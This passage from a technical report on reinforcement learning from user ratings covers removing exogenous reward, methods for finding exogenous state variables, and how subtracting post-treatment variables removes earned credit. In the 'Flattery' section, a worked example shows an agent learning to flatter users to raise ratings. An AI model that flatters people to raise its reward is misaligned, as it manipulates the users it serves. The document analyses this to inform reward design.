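Trimponias and Dietterich contrast this with earlier work by Efroni and colleagues, in which the reward depends only on endogenous variables and the agent can ignore the exogenous ones. That setup would usefully shrink a chat assistant's state, but it rules out cases like the workaround and would leave no exogenous reward to subtract.

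### What subtraction removes that a baseline leaves

For a single rating, subtracting the exogenous reward adds nothing to the baselines described earlier. A regression of the rating on X and Z gives 3.2 + X + Z, because it includes the average effect of the answers. This is the same function as the baseline that uses an outage log, so the variance of the gradient estimate is 0.0625 either way.

The methods differ when several rewards follow an action. A state-dependent baseline removes the exogenous reward expected from the current state onward. Subtracting the exogenous reward at every step also removes the deviations from that expectation caused by the path the exogenous variables actually take. Like the input-dependent baselines of Mao and colleagues, this subtraction leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

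Suppose a user asks ten questions and rates every answer. An outage either begins just after the first answer and lasts for the rest of the session, or does not occur, so Z is the same in all ten ratings. The system credits each answer with all the ratings that follow, in case it affects them. Before the first answer, the state-dependent baseline is the expected sum of the ratings, 32 + 10X. The actual sum then shifts five stars above or below this baseline depending on whether the outage occurs, which no baseline computed before the answer can predict.

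| What the system subtracts | Variance for the first answer if one outage affects all ten ratings | Variance for the first answer if each rating has its own outage |
|---|---|---|
| the state value, 32 + 10X | 6.965 | 1.340 |
| 3.2 + X + Z from every rating | 0.715 | 0.715 |

The table gives the variance of the first answer's part of the policy gradient estimate. The expected gradient is 0.1 in every case. In the long-outage case, reaching a standard error of 0.025 takes 11,144 sessions with the baseline alone and 1,144 with the exogenous reward removed. The variance of 0.715 that remains after this removal comes from the noise and the agent's choice of answers. From the second answer on, the state includes the long outage, so an accurate baseline also removes the outage's effect on the variance.

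An input-dependent baseline can also correct for how the path changes the effect of later actions, which subtracting an additive part can't do. But it is much harder to learn. Removing the exogenous reward only requires predicting each reward from the exogenous variables at that moment.

Removal also works with methods that have no baseline. Dietterich and colleagues used Q-learning, which estimates Q(s, a) directly and chooses actions with high estimates. Exogenous rewards enter those estimates, so the algorithm needs a low learning rate to average them out.

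In the later paper's simulations, PPO trained a value model in both cases but learned far more slowly from the full reward than from the endogenous reward. This fits the argument that a state-dependent baseline leaves exogenous variance behind. The value model may also have been inaccurate, so the result does not show how much of the gap comes from the realised path.

### When removal raises the variance

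Less variance in the reward usually means faster learning, but subtracting the exogenous reward does not always lower the variance. Let B_exo and B_end be the exogenous and endogenous returns under a fixed policy. The variance of the full return is

Var(B_exo + B_end) = Var(B_exo) + Var(B_end) + 2 Cov(B_exo, B_end).

After removal, only Var(B_end) remains. Removal therefore lowers the variance of the return only if

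Var(B_exo) > −2 Cov(B_exo, B_end).

Dietterich and colleagues derive this covariance condition from the number of trial runs needed to estimate a policy's value from a given starting state. By Chebyshev's inequality, Var(B) / (δε²) runs are enough to keep the chance of an error larger than ε at or below δ. Most algorithms do more than estimate one policy's value, but the paper argues that fitting a value function or estimating a gradient is difficult for closely related reasons.

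The condition fails only if the two returns are negatively correlated, because the variance on the left cannot be negative. Even with a perfect negative correlation, it holds if the standard deviation of the exogenous return is more than twice that of the endogenous return. It also holds if the exogenous reward is pure noise with a mean of zero in every state. For other cases, Dietterich and colleagues give formulas for computing the variance and covariance step by step, but the formulas require a model of how the state changes.

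They also built a test that violates the condition. It has one exogenous number x and one endogenous number y:

x′ = 0.9x + noise, y′ = 0.9y + a + 0.1x + noise.

The exogenous reward is exp(−|x + 3| / 5), which is highest at x = −3. The endogenous reward is exp(−|y − 3| / 5), which is highest at y = 3, so the best policy pushes y towards 3. A rise in x tends to lower the exogenous reward, but it also pushes y up, which tends to raise the endogenous reward. The condition requires the variance of the exogenous return to exceed 0.388, but it was 0.235. Removing the exogenous return therefore raises the variance of the return by 0.153.

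Dietterich and colleagues compared Q-learning on three kinds of reward, averaged over 200 runs. As the theory predicts, the agent learned more slowly from the true endogenous reward than from the full reward. But when their two search algorithms found the exogenous part from data, the agent learned as fast as it did from the full reward. All the runs ended well before the agent found the best policy, so the test compares only early progress.

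The 2018 paper attributes the surprising result to additional exogenous state that the algorithms discovered, which weakened the negative correlation. That is hard to reconcile with the later paper, which points out that in such linear systems a single action variable can directly affect only one dimension of the state. A two-dimensional state therefore has one exogenous dimension, which here is x itself.

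The regression is a more likely explanation. The algorithms estimated the exogenous reward by predicting the full reward from x. Because a high x also goes with a high y, the prediction included part of the endogenous reward. This partly cancelled the effect of x on the exogenous reward, so the regression subtracted less than the true exogenous reward.

The reported figures suggest that subtracting less was right. By the control variate formula, the best fraction of the exogenous return to subtract is

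1 + Cov(B_exo, B_end) / Var(B_exo) = 1 − 0.194 / 0.235 = 0.17.

Subtracting 17% of the exogenous reward lowers the variance of the full return by only 0.007, whereas subtracting all of it raises the variance by 0.153. At best, then, rescaling the exogenous reward could roughly tie with the full reward, which is about what the agent achieved. The invariance permits subtracting any fraction, because a fraction of an exogenous reward still depends only on exogenous variables.

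### An assistant that helps most when users are unhappiest

Ratings can violate the condition in the same way if an assistant is most useful when things go wrong. Suppose an outage occurs half the time and lowers the rating by one star, and the assistant recovers 0.8 stars by offering a workaround only during outages. The outage's effect on the rating has a variance of 0.25, the workaround's effect has a variance of 0.16, and their covariance is −0.2. The condition fails because the variance of the outage's effect, 0.25, is less than twice the magnitude of the covariance, 0.4.

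Leaving aside leniency and noise, the variance of the ratings is only 0.01, because the assistant makes up for most of the damage from each outage. If the system subtracts the full effect of the outage, ratings during outages end up 0.8 stars higher than the others, and the variance rises to 0.16. Subtracting the full effect raises the variance here whenever the assistant makes up for more than half of the damage.

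A regression on past ratings avoids the problem. This assistant's ratings are only 0.2 stars lower during outages, so the regression corrects for a drop of 0.2 stars instead of a full star. The assistant still gets credit for the workaround, because a reply without it during an outage would get the same correction and score 0.8 stars lower.

A fixed correction, such as adding one star to every rating given during an outage, would cause the higher variance, as would a regression fitted to ratings of an older assistant that did not offer workarounds. Neither would change which policy is best, and a baseline that includes the outage status would remove the extra variance if the status is known before the reply. The system should still compare the variance of returns before and after subtraction, because a regression that reduces the variance of single ratings can increase the variance of their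 sum over a long conversation.

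## Finding exogenous variables in data

A designer can list some exogenous variables by hand, such as the entries in a server log, but much of what a system records about a user is harder to classify. Trimponias and Dietterich (last revised January 2026) look for exogenous variables in the agent's own experience. If the agent cannot affect a variable, neither the agent's actions nor anything else it affects should help predict the variable's next value once the present value is known.

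### From recorded transitions to a new reward

The procedure has five steps:

1. The agent explores while learning from the full reward, and the system records each state s, action a, reward r and next state s′. In the main experiments this phase lasted 2,000 to 10,000 steps.
2. A search algorithm looks for the largest part x of the state whose next value x′ is independent of the action and of the rest of the state, y, given x.
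3. A regression predicts the reward from x alone. Its prediction f(x) is the estimated exogenous reward.
4. The system replaces each reward r with r − f(x) and continues training the agent on this residual.
5. It updates the regression regularly as new data arrive. Repeating the search brought no similar benefit, so the system runs it only once.

The decomposition theorem from the previous section justifies the fourth step, provided that x really is exogenous.

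The search covers weighted sums of the recorded variables as well as the variables themselves. Suppose a system records two sentiment scores, 0.7Z + 0.3M and 0.4Z + 0.6M, where Z is the outage and M is a mood that the agent can affect. Neither score is exogenous, but twice the first minus the second equals Z. In general, the goal is to find a matrix W such that x = Wᵀs is exogenous, where s is the state and each column of W contains the weights of one sum. The columns are perpendicular, have length 1, and together define a subspace of the state space.

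Trimponias and Dietterich prove that combining two valid exogenous subspaces gives another valid one, so there is a single largest exogenous subspace that contains all the others. The data determine only the subspace, not the axes within it, so a team may find it hard to say what the system is subtracting. The largest subspace can also include many variables unrelated to the reward, which can make the regression less accurate. The paper recommends feature selection or regularisation to limit this.

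### Measuring independence

The standard measure for the second step is the conditional mutual information

I(x′; y, a | x) = E[log (P(x′ | x, y, a) / P(x′ | x))].

The conditional mutual information I(x′; y, a | x) is the average amount of information that y and a add about x′ when x is known. It is zero exactly when x′ is independent of y and a given x, which is the factorisation the theory requires.

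Conditional mutual information is difficult to estimate for variables with many dimensions. Trimponias and Dietterich replace it with the conditional correlation coefficient (CCC), which requires only covariances. Write v for y and a together, and Σ(p, q) for the matrix of covariances between p and q. Then

V = Σ(x′, x′)^(−1/2) · [Σ(x′, v) − Σ(x′, x) Σ(x, x)^(−1) Σ(x, v)] · Σ(v, v)^(−1/2),

CCC = tr(VᵀV).

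The bracket contains the covariance between x′ and v after a linear adjustment for x. The outer factors rescale it so that units do not matter, and the trace sums the squares of its entries. If x is a single number and the agent chooses its action at random, the CCC with the action is the squared correlation between the action and x′.

For normally distributed variables, the CCC is zero exactly when the conditional mutual information is zero, but for other variables it can be zero even when the dependence is strong. Suppose a joke raises half the users' moods by one point and lowers the other half's by one point. If the agent tells jokes at random, telling one does not correlate with the user's next mood, so the CCC is zero. Yet an agent that learned who likes jokes could improve moods considerably.

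A CCC estimated from finite data is almost never exactly zero, so the algorithms accept any subspace with a CCC below 0.05. Trimponias and Dietterich chose this threshold by trying random settings and say they lack theoretical guidance for it. They suggest starting at about 0.1 and lowering the threshold until the subspace or the agent's performance stops changing.

### Three search algorithms

The Global Rank Descending Scheme (GRDS) begins by treating the whole state as exogenous. It looks for the W with the lowest CCC, and if that CCC is not below the threshold, it tries again with one dimension fewer. It cannot save time by halving the number of dimensions, because part of a valid subspace may be invalid. For example, heavy server load may cause outages, and users who retry after an outage may increase the load. Load and outages then pass the test together, but neither passes alone, because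 the other counts as part of y and helps to predict the variable being tested.

The Stepwise Rank Ascending Scheme (SRAS) starts with no dimensions and adds one at a time, which makes each search much smaller. Because y is not yet determined, SRAS first tests only whether the action helps to predict the new dimension. If it doesn't, SRAS keeps the dimension and runs the full test on all the dimensions kept so far. If they fail, SRAS still keeps them, because a later dimension may complete the set, as load would complete outages.

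The action-only test can miss variables that the agent affects indirectly. Suppose an answer affects a user's trust, and trust affects how often the user returns the following week. The answer does not directly help to predict next week's visits, so visits pass the action-only test even though the agent affects them. The full test can detect this effect because trust, which belongs to y, predicts visits.

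Simplified-GRDS goes through the dimensions in the same order as GRDS, but minimises the action-only CCC and uses the full test only to check the result.

| Algorithm | Direction of search | What the idealised version guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| GRDS | from the whole state downwards | a valid subspace, and the largest one |
| SRAS | from nothing upwards | a valid subspace, perhaps not the largest |
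| Simplified-GRDS | from the whole state downwards | a valid subspace, perhaps not the largest |

The idealised versions use the exact conditional mutual information, require it to be zero and solve every optimisation problem perfectly. The proofs also assume finitely many states and actions, and a policy that keeps visiting every state and trying every action there. The guarantees do not cover a CCC that is merely below 0.05. If the threshold is too high, GRDS can stop too early and return too large a subspace.

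Random exploration also matters because a policy that reacts to the state can create misleading correlations. If an assistant gives plain answers whenever server load is high, plain answers will predict outages without causing them. If the system has not recorded the load, outages may fail the test for exogeneity. This mistake would leave noise in the reward but would not remove any credit.

### Linear problems with up to 50 dimensions

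Trimponias and Dietterich first tested the algorithms on six simulated problems with 5 to 50 dimensions, about half of them exogenous by design. At each step the agent chose one of ten numbers between −1 and +1 to add to every endogenous variable. The endogenous reward was highest when these variables averaged 1. The exogenous reward was −3 times the average of the exogenous variables. The agents used PPO, and each result is an average over 20 random seeds.

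In the problems with 5 and 10 dimensions, the agent trained on the full reward showed no sign of learning. In the larger problems, it ended at roughly half the performance of the other agents. With 50 dimensions, the agents trained on the residual needed about 40 policy updates. Trimponias and Dietterich stopped training the full-reward agent after 65 updates and extended its learning curve in a straight line to estimate that it would have needed 132. Since learning curves often flatten, the true number could be higher.

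Simplified-GRDS and SRAS matched an agent that received the true endogenous reward from the start, as did GRDS except in the smallest problem. The search took little time. With 50 dimensions, 65 updates took 1,472 seconds with the full reward, 1,635 with Simplified-GRDS and 2,009 with SRAS.

Tuning PPO would probably not have closed the gap. In the smallest problem, changing the batch size, the learning rate or the number of steps per update raised the full-reward agent's average reward from 0.45 to at most 0.50. But Trimponias and Dietterich varied only one setting at a time, so changing several together might have helped more.

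### More exogenous dimensions than planned

The 50-dimensional problem was designed with 25 exogenous variables, but Simplified-GRDS found 49 exogenous dimensions in every run. In the other five problems, it also classified all but one dimension as exogenous. The remaining dimension is the only one that a single action variable can directly affect.

This is true of the immediate effect, but effects can spread. A car's accelerator directly changes only its speed, which then changes its position. In these problems the endogenous variables influence one another with random weights, so an equal push to all of them will generally have unequal effects one step later. Some of the 24 extra dimensions are therefore probably endogenous in this report's sense, with an indirect effect too weak to exceed the threshold.

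Trimponias and Dietterich write that such indirect effects do not arise in their linear problems, but their description of a later test suggests otherwise. The test problem had 70 dimensions, 30 of them exogenous by design. Twenty action variables directly controlled 20 of the other 40 dimensions and indirectly controlled the remaining 20. GRDS and Simplified-GRDS both found 50 exogenous dimensions, so up to 20 of these were dimensions that the agent could affect.

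The extra dimensions did no visible harm. In this problem and five others with several action variables, agents that used Simplified-GRDS or SRAS learned faster than one given the true endogenous reward. The paper attributes this to a further reduction in variance from subtracting more dimensions. But the actions in these problems had strong immediate effects on the average that determined the reward. The results would be less reassuring for an assistant whose main benefit to users builds up slowly.

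### Nonlinear problems and a road network

The algorithms worked well on a 30-dimensional problem with nonlinear exogenous rewards, where a small neural network replaced the linear regression. Nonlinear state transitions were harder to handle. Trimponias and Dietterich built three such problems with 10 dimensions each and ran 15 seeds per method.

On two of them, Simplified-GRDS and SRAS performed as well as the agent given the true endogenous reward. GRDS failed badly and its results varied widely between runs, although it always found the expected nine exogenous dimensions. A ten-dimensional state has infinitely many nine-dimensional subspaces, so GRDS could find the right number of dimensions but the wrong subspace. If the subspace includes the direction in which the action moves the state, the regression can subtract much of the endogenous reward. Trimponias and Dietterich suspect that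 GRDS gets stuck because its optimisation problems are so large.

On the third problem, Simplified-GRDS found only 3.6 exogenous dimensions on average, and the agent learned poorly. Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.1 increased the average to nine, and the agent then performed as well as the one given the true endogenous reward. GRDS found 7.7 dimensions at both thresholds. The higher threshold helped here because the CCC was overestimating the dependence, but a higher threshold also causes more variables that the agent does affect to be treated as exogenous.

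In the road network test, which had discrete states, the agent travelled between nine junctions, and each road it took lowered its reward. Four random exogenous variables, representing influences such as traffic and snow, also changed the reward. The state consisted of these four variables and nine numbers showing which junction the agent was at.

| Algorithm | Exogenous dimensions found, fixed outcomes | Exogenous dimensions found, random outcomes |
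|---|---|---|
| GRDS | 9.5 | 9.7 |
| Simplified-GRDS | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| SRAS | 2.1 | 2.8 |

With fixed outcomes, agents trained on the rewards from GRDS and Simplified-GRDS did as well as an agent trained on the true endogenous reward, while the SRAS agent levelled off at a lower performance. With random outcomes, the GRDS and Simplified-GRDS agents did slightly worse than the agent with the true endogenous reward, and the SRAS agent did a little worse still. All three learned far faster than the agent trained on the full reward, so removing even two or three exogenous dimensions can be useful. According to Trimponias and Dietterich, the additional dimensions combined junction indicators that depended weakly or not at all on the action.

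They recommend Simplified-GRDS overall because it was the most consistent and usually the fastest. To decide how much data to collect, they suggest repeating the search about every 250 steps until the subspace keeps the same number of dimensions and hardly rotates.

### A simulator built from a mobile phone network

For one test in their 2018 paper, Dietterich and colleagues built a simulator by joining segments of hourly records collected over five days from a real mobile network with 105 cells. The agent set the signal strength at which a phone may switch to another frequency band. The reward was minus the percentage of users with low bandwidth. The state had five features, including the number of active users and the quality of the channel.

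Q-learning on the residual converged after 165 steps with both the global and the stepwise algorithm, early versions of GRDS and SRAS. At that point, Q-learning on the full reward had achieved 73% as much improvement over the manufacturer's recommended settings. It needed another 90 steps, or about 54% more, to achieve the rest. These figures are averages over 20 runs.

This saving is worthwhile but much smaller than the threefold saving on the 50-dimensional problem, where the exogenous reward was large by design. The phone network is probably a better guide to the saving to expect in a real application, though five days of data from one network are limited evidence.

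### A mood that passes the test

The threshold causes a more serious problem when an agent has a small effect that accumulates. Suppose a user's mood M changes from one reply to the next according to

M′ = 0.9M + 0.2A + noise,

where the noise has a variance of 0.25. The agent chooses A = 1, a friendly reply, or A = 0, a neutral one, at random with equal probability. The CCC between the next mood and the action follows in three steps:

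1. The variance of A is 0.25, so its covariance with the next mood is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.
2. The variance of the mood settles at (0.25 + 0.2² × 0.25) / (1 − 0.9²) = 1.37.
3. The squared correlation is 0.05² / (1.37 × 0.25) = 0.007.

This is far below 0.05, so mood is classified as exogenous. If nothing else in the state responds to the action, GRDS accepts the whole state as exogenous on its first attempt.

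But a friendly reply raises the user's next mood by 0.2, and 90% of any change in mood carries over to the following reply. An agent that is always friendly therefore raises mood by 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2 points more in the long run than one that is always neutral.

Suppose also that each point of mood adds 0.3 stars to a rating and that a friendly reply immediately lowers the rating by 0.1 stars because it is longer. Always being friendly then raises each rating by 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 stars. The regression on mood subtracts 0.3M, which leaves only the 0.1-star reduction in the residual. The agent therefore learns to be neutral, and its ratings are 0.5 stars lower than if it were always friendly.

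The more persistent the mood, the worse the test performs:

| Share of mood that carries over | CCC | Long-run effect of always being friendly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.038 | 0.2 points |
| 0.5 | 0.029 | 0.4 points |
| 0.9 | 0.007 | 2 points |
| 0.99 | 0.0008 | 20 points |

The CCC falls as mood becomes more persistent, because it measures the effect of one reply relative to the total variance of mood, and persistence increases that variance. If more than about 97.5% of the mood carries over, the CCC stays below 0.05 no matter how strongly each reply affects mood.

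The 3,000 transitions are more than enough to show that the action affects the next mood. An ordinary regression of the next mood on the present mood and the action would estimate the effect of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.018. A test of statistical significance would therefore detect this effect, but it would miss much weaker effects that also accumulate.

For the action-only test, Trimponias and Dietterich discuss checking whether an action predicts a variable several steps later. This can reveal effects that pass through other variables, such as the effect of trust on visits. It does not help with mood, because the effect of a single friendly reply fades with every step. A better check randomly assigns each user 20 friendly or 20 neutral replies in a row. The difference in mood then grows to 1.76 points, and the CCC between the assignment and the final mood, given the initial mood, is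 0.37.

### Applying the search to ratings

Neither paper tests the method on human ratings. Besides the need for an additive reward, discussed earlier, Trimponias and Dietterich name three limits that matter for such an application:

- The exogenous variables must be weighted sums of the recorded ones. A neural network could relax this, but they leave it to future work.
- The regression removes only the average effect of x, not the noise.
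- All their experiments had rewards at almost every step. With sparse rewards, they expect the regression to be harder.

Most conversations receive no user rating. The search for x does not use the reward, so it could run on every conversation, including the unrated ones. Only the regression would need ratings.

The number of dimensions may be a greater problem. A system might represent each conversation by 1,000 numbers from a language model. Even if these numbers vary independently from step to step and the action affects none of them, their CCC with a random action would be roughly 0.1 with 10,000 transitions. This would exceed the threshold only because 1,000 small accidental correlations add up. The same threshold can therefore lead a team to classify a mood that the agent controls as exogenous, and to reject a large state that really is exogenous. A team would do better to start with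 few variables and base the threshold on the amount of data.

### Methods that look for what the agent controls

Other researchers search for the endogenous part of the state instead, usually so that the agent can ignore everything else.

*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (Efroni, Foster and colleagues, 2022) studies states made up of d variables, of which the agent can affect at most k. A state with 100 yes-or-no variables has about 10³⁰ possible values, but if the agent can affect only five of them, those five have just 32 combinations. The data needed by the paper's algorithm, ExoRL, grows with the number of these combinations and only with the logarithm of d. The paper's setting has no exogenous reward to subtract.

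The analysis by Efroni and colleagues explains why cases like the mood example are hard. If an action has only a small effect on a variable, determining whether the variable is exogenous can take an impractical amount of data. An action may also have a large effect, but only in a state the agent has to plan to reach. For instance, an assistant might be able to restore a user's trust only after it has found the cause of a recurring fault. Efroni and colleagues conclude that testing first and exploring afterwards is not enough. Trimponias and Dietterich follow a similar order, since they search for exogenous variables once, after an early phase of training.

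ExoRL instead alternates between testing and exploring. It builds up a set of certainly endogenous variables that is large enough for finding a good policy, without having to prove that the remaining variables are exogenous. This works well for choosing actions, but subtracting a reward requires that proof.

Several methods for complex observations such as images use inverse models, which predict the agent's action from the observations before and after it. Background events that do not respond to the action do not help this prediction, so the model can drop them. Path Predictive Elimination (PPE) runs fixed sequences of actions from the same starting point and learns to identify from the final observation which sequence it ran. It requires nearly deterministic dynamics and a return to the starting point after every episode, which would be impossible with a live user.

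*Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) introduced AC-State, an algorithm that doesn't need a fixed starting point. From the present observation and one several steps later, AC-State predicts the first action taken between them. It also limits how much information its summary of each observation can contain, which forces the summary to leave out the background.

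Predicting over several steps helps a model distinguish places that look the same. Suppose a building has two identical rooms. A model that predicts only one step ahead can recognise a move to the left in either room, so it may treat the rooms as the same. To predict the first move towards a distant place, a model has to tell the rooms apart. Lamb and colleagues report that AC-State recovered the controllable state almost perfectly in tests on a robot arm with changing light and background, a maze with other agents and a simulated house.

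The guarantee for AC-State applies only if the controllable part has a finite number of states and changes deterministically, and the agent can get from any of these states to any other within a limited number of steps. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) lists these conditions and cites later work showing that AC-State can still fail, for example when the controllable state moves in a repeating cycle. That later work proposes adding a model that predicts the next state.

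Users' moods violate the requirement of deterministic change. Lamb and colleagues also do not allow exogenous variables to influence the controllable part at all. An outage that annoys users would therefore have to count as part of the controllable state, although a designer wants to subtract exactly this kind of influence. Moods would also give an inverse model little information about the reply. In the mood example, even a perfect inverse model that is given the moods before and after a reply would guess correctly whether the reply was friendly only 58% of the time, against 50% by chance.

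*Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) uses the model behind PPE and AC-State to study how systems infer actions from video. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) and *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) both build on an explicit split between endogenous and exogenous variables. The latter gives the example of inventory control, where the stock is endogenous and customer demand is exogenous. A rating system could use such methods for outages and other variables with a known cause, but for mood or patience it would first need an experiment to test whether the agent affects them.

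## When subtraction removes credit the agent earned

Subtracting the effect of a user's mood from the rating also removes credit for any reply that improved the mood. The harm depends on which replies could have changed the mood and where in the calculation the subtraction happens.

### Baselines and rewards have different conditions

In a conversation with several replies and no discount, the gradient term for the reply at step t is

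(rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … − bₜ) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ).

The baseline bₜ enters this term only. A quantity subtracted from a reward enters the term of every action that came before that reward. The conditions are therefore different:

- A baseline for one step may use anything that the action at that step does not affect, including the results of earlier actions.
- A component removed from the reward must be unaffected by every action.

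When the agent chooses between two answers with equal probability, the expected gradient for that choice after any subtraction is

0.25 × (effect of the choice on the return − effect of the choice on the subtracted quantity).

Subtracting something that the choice itself raises therefore removes credit.

### The same mistake in experiments

Experimenters make this mistake when they adjust for a post-treatment variable, meaning one measured after the treatment that the treatment may have changed. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) reviewed 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals and found that 35 adjusted for one.

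They also ran their own experiment to show the damage. About 1,200 people read a short biography of Allison Eid, a judge on the Colorado Supreme Court, and rated on a four-point scale how likely they would be to vote to keep her in office. For a random half, the biography added that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This lowered support by 0.214 points.

Montgomery and colleagues then adjusted for how far each reader's politics seemed to be from Eid's, which they had measured after the reader saw the biography. The estimated effect shrank to −0.057 and was no longer statistically significant. Among readers who placed themselves close to her, it became positive, at +0.257. The added sentence had made Eid look more conservative, so the readers who felt close to her after seeing it were more conservative than those who felt close without it. The adjustment therefore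 undid the randomisation by comparing different kinds of people.

Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2020), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, use causal diagrams to work out which adjustments are safe. Applied to ratings, their main cases are:

| Variable | Example | Effect of adjusting for it |
|---|---|---|
| causes the rating only | leniency | no bias, more precision |
| causes a mediator | rain that affects mood | no bias, often more precision |
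| mediator | mood that the reply improved | blocks the part of the effect that runs through it |
| result of a mediator | warmth of the user's next message | blocks some of that part |
| result of the reply that shares a hidden cause with the rating | warmth that also reflects the user's day | bias in either direction |
| result of the rating | a comment explaining the stars | bias |
| result of the reply, otherwise unrelated to the rating | length of the reply | no bias if the regression includes the reply |

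The fifth case can reverse the sign of the credit. Suppose a better answer raises the warmth of the user's next message by one point. A good day raises both the warmth and the rating equally, but the system has no record of the user's day. Warmth itself has no effect on the rating. A regression of the rating on warmth and the answer still gives warmth a coefficient of 1, because warmth is the only sign of the user's day. Subtracting warmth changes the better answer's estimated effect from its actual value of 0.4 to 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. The estimate is negative because, among users who write equally warm messages, those who got the better answer were having a worse day.

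The condition in the last row is easy to miss. Cinelli and colleagues consider regressions that include the treatment, but systems that clean rewards often predict the rating without the reply itself as an input. If better answers are always 100 words longer and get 0.4 more stars, such a regression attributes the 0.4 stars to length. Subtracting them removes all the agent's credit for the better answers, even though length had no effect on the rating.

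### A mood created by an earlier reply

Suppose a conversation has two replies and a single rating at the end:

R = 3 + X + M + Z + 0.4A₂ + e, with M = 0.6A₁ + W.

M is the user's mood before the second reply, measured in the stars it adds to the rating. The first reply is friendly (A₁ = 1) or neutral (A₁ = 0), and the second is better or plain, as before. W is the weather's effect on mood, which is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. The agent chooses each reply at random, with equal probability for the two options, and its baselines already include X.

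| What the system does | Expected gradient, first reply | Expected gradient, second reply | Variance, first reply | Variance, second reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ignores mood | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.198 | 0.210 |
| uses mood in the second reply's baseline | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.198 | 0.125 |
| subtracts mood from the rating | 0 | 0.1 | 0.135 | 0.125 |
| subtracts the weather's effect from the rating and uses mood in the second reply's baseline | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.135 | 0.125 |

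Mood is a valid baseline for the second reply because that reply comes too late to change it. But subtracting mood from the rating cuts the first reply's gradient from 0.15 to 0, so the agent never learns to be friendly. Subtracting the weather's effect instead, as in the last row, reduces the variance by just as much and preserves the first reply's gradient, but it requires a record of the weather and an estimate of its effect.

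Subtracting a poor measure of mood removes part of the credit. If a sentiment score equals M plus an independent error with the same variance as M, its regression coefficient is 0.5. Subtracting half the score leaves the first reply with a gradient of 0.075.

Subtracting mood from the reward removes the first reply's credit, but using mood to predict the return can help the system credit that reply early. A value model that includes mood predicts a higher rating after a friendly reply, so the temporal-difference error credits the reply immediately. This error averages +0.3 after a friendly reply and −0.3 after a neutral one.

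### Flattery

Now suppose the first reply can be either flattering or neutral. Flattery raises mood by the same 0.6 stars but makes the reply worse, which lowers the rating by 0.2. The rating rises by 0.4 overall, so the expected gradient is +0.1 and the agent learns to flatter. If the system subtracts mood from the rating, only the loss of quality remains, so the gradient becomes −0.05 and the agent learns not to flatter.

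Many designers would want this, but flattery is causally no different from the friendly reply in the previous example. The agent caused the better mood both times, and the difference is that the designer approves of only one of the causes.

Subtracting the effect of mood from ratings discourages flattery, but it also removes credit for useful work that improves the user's mood. If a working fix raises the rating by 0.8 stars, and 0.6 of that comes from the user's relief, the agent gets credit for only 0.2. A designer whose only objection is to flattery would do better to penalise it directly, provided that a classifier or an annotator can recognise it.

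### A user average that catches up with the agent

The running average of a user's ratings can absorb an improvement that the agent made. Suppose the system updates the average after each rating:

b ← b + 0.1 · (R − b).

Suppose an assistant spends one conversation learning how a user likes their code explained, and each of the user's next 200 ratings is 0.5 stars higher as a result. That conversation earned 100 stars. If the system subtracts a running average that moves 10% of the way toward each new rating, the gain counts as 0.5 stars in the first rating, 0.45 in the second and 0.405 in the third, as the average catches up. Over all 200 ratings, the gain adds up to about 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 stars, so the subtraction removes 95% of the credit.

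A slower average keeps more of the credit. With a rate of 0.01, the 200 ratings give a total of 43. However, a slower average also takes longer to follow real changes in leniency, which Koren found even from one day to the next. His separate correction for each day makes sense for predicting film ratings, but it would attribute a good day to the user even when the assistant brought it about.

There is a stranger consequence. Each update moves the average by a tenth of the adjusted rating, so the adjusted ratings always add up to

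10 × (final average − starting average).

The last ten ratings supply about 65% of the weight in the final average, and early ratings hardly matter. Training on this average therefore favors an assistant that does its best work just before the user leaves.

The running average is still a valid baseline if the system freezes it when the agent acts. If a user has averaged 3.0 stars so far, the baseline for the next 200 ratings is 200 × 3.0 = 600. An action that raises each of those ratings to 3.5 then gets full credit for the 100 extra stars.

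### An average advantage of zero

Subtracting a baseline also makes the resulting numbers useless for judging the agent as a whole. V(s) is already the average of Q(s, a) over the agent's own choices, so the average advantage is

Σₐ π(a | s) · (Q(s, a) − V(s)) = V(s) − V(s) = 0,

whatever the policy is. An assistant that always gives plain answers averages 3.0 stars in the rated-answer example, and one that always gives better answers averages 3.4. Both have an average advantage of zero, because each is compared with itself.

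If the measured average advantage is well above zero, the value model is probably out of date and still predicts the ratings of an earlier, worse policy. During training, this average may rise and then fall back even though the assistant keeps the whole improvement. With group baselines, the average can't show improvement either, because the leave-one-out advantages in each group add up to zero. To find out whether the assistant has improved, a team has to look at the ratings themselves.

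### Harsh users who stop rating

Raw ratings can also mislead, because the agent can affect who gives them. Suppose a new style of answer is no better than the old one, but half of the harsh users who receive it don't rate it. Lenient users then make up two thirds of the raters instead of half, and the average of X rises from 0 to 2/3 − 1/3 = 0.33. The new style seems to be 0.33 stars better, which is nearly as large as the gain from the better answer in the example. An agent that trains only on rated conversations with a flat baseline learns to use the new style because fewer harsh users rate it.

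A baseline for each user removes this gain because it compares every rating with that user's usual rating. The agent caused the rise of 0.33, but removing it is correct because neither lenient nor harsh users rate the new style higher than the old one.

User baselines don't help if a user's decision to skip the rating depends on the particular conversation. Suppose that half of the users who experience an outage skip the rating after a new-style answer, regardless of their leniency. The average of Z among the remaining raters is then 0.17 instead of 0, and correcting this requires an outage log. If users skip the rating because the answer was poor, neither user baselines nor an outage log is enough, because the missing ratings are the ones that would have shown that it was poor.

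Coppock (2019) describes the same difficulty in experiments that test officials for discrimination. In one, election officials answered 70.5% of emails from senders with non-Latino white names and 64.8% of those from senders with Latino names. The researchers also compared how friendly the replies were, but only for emails that got one. The officials who reply to a Latino name may differ from those who reply to a white name, so random assignment no longer ensures that the two groups are comparable.

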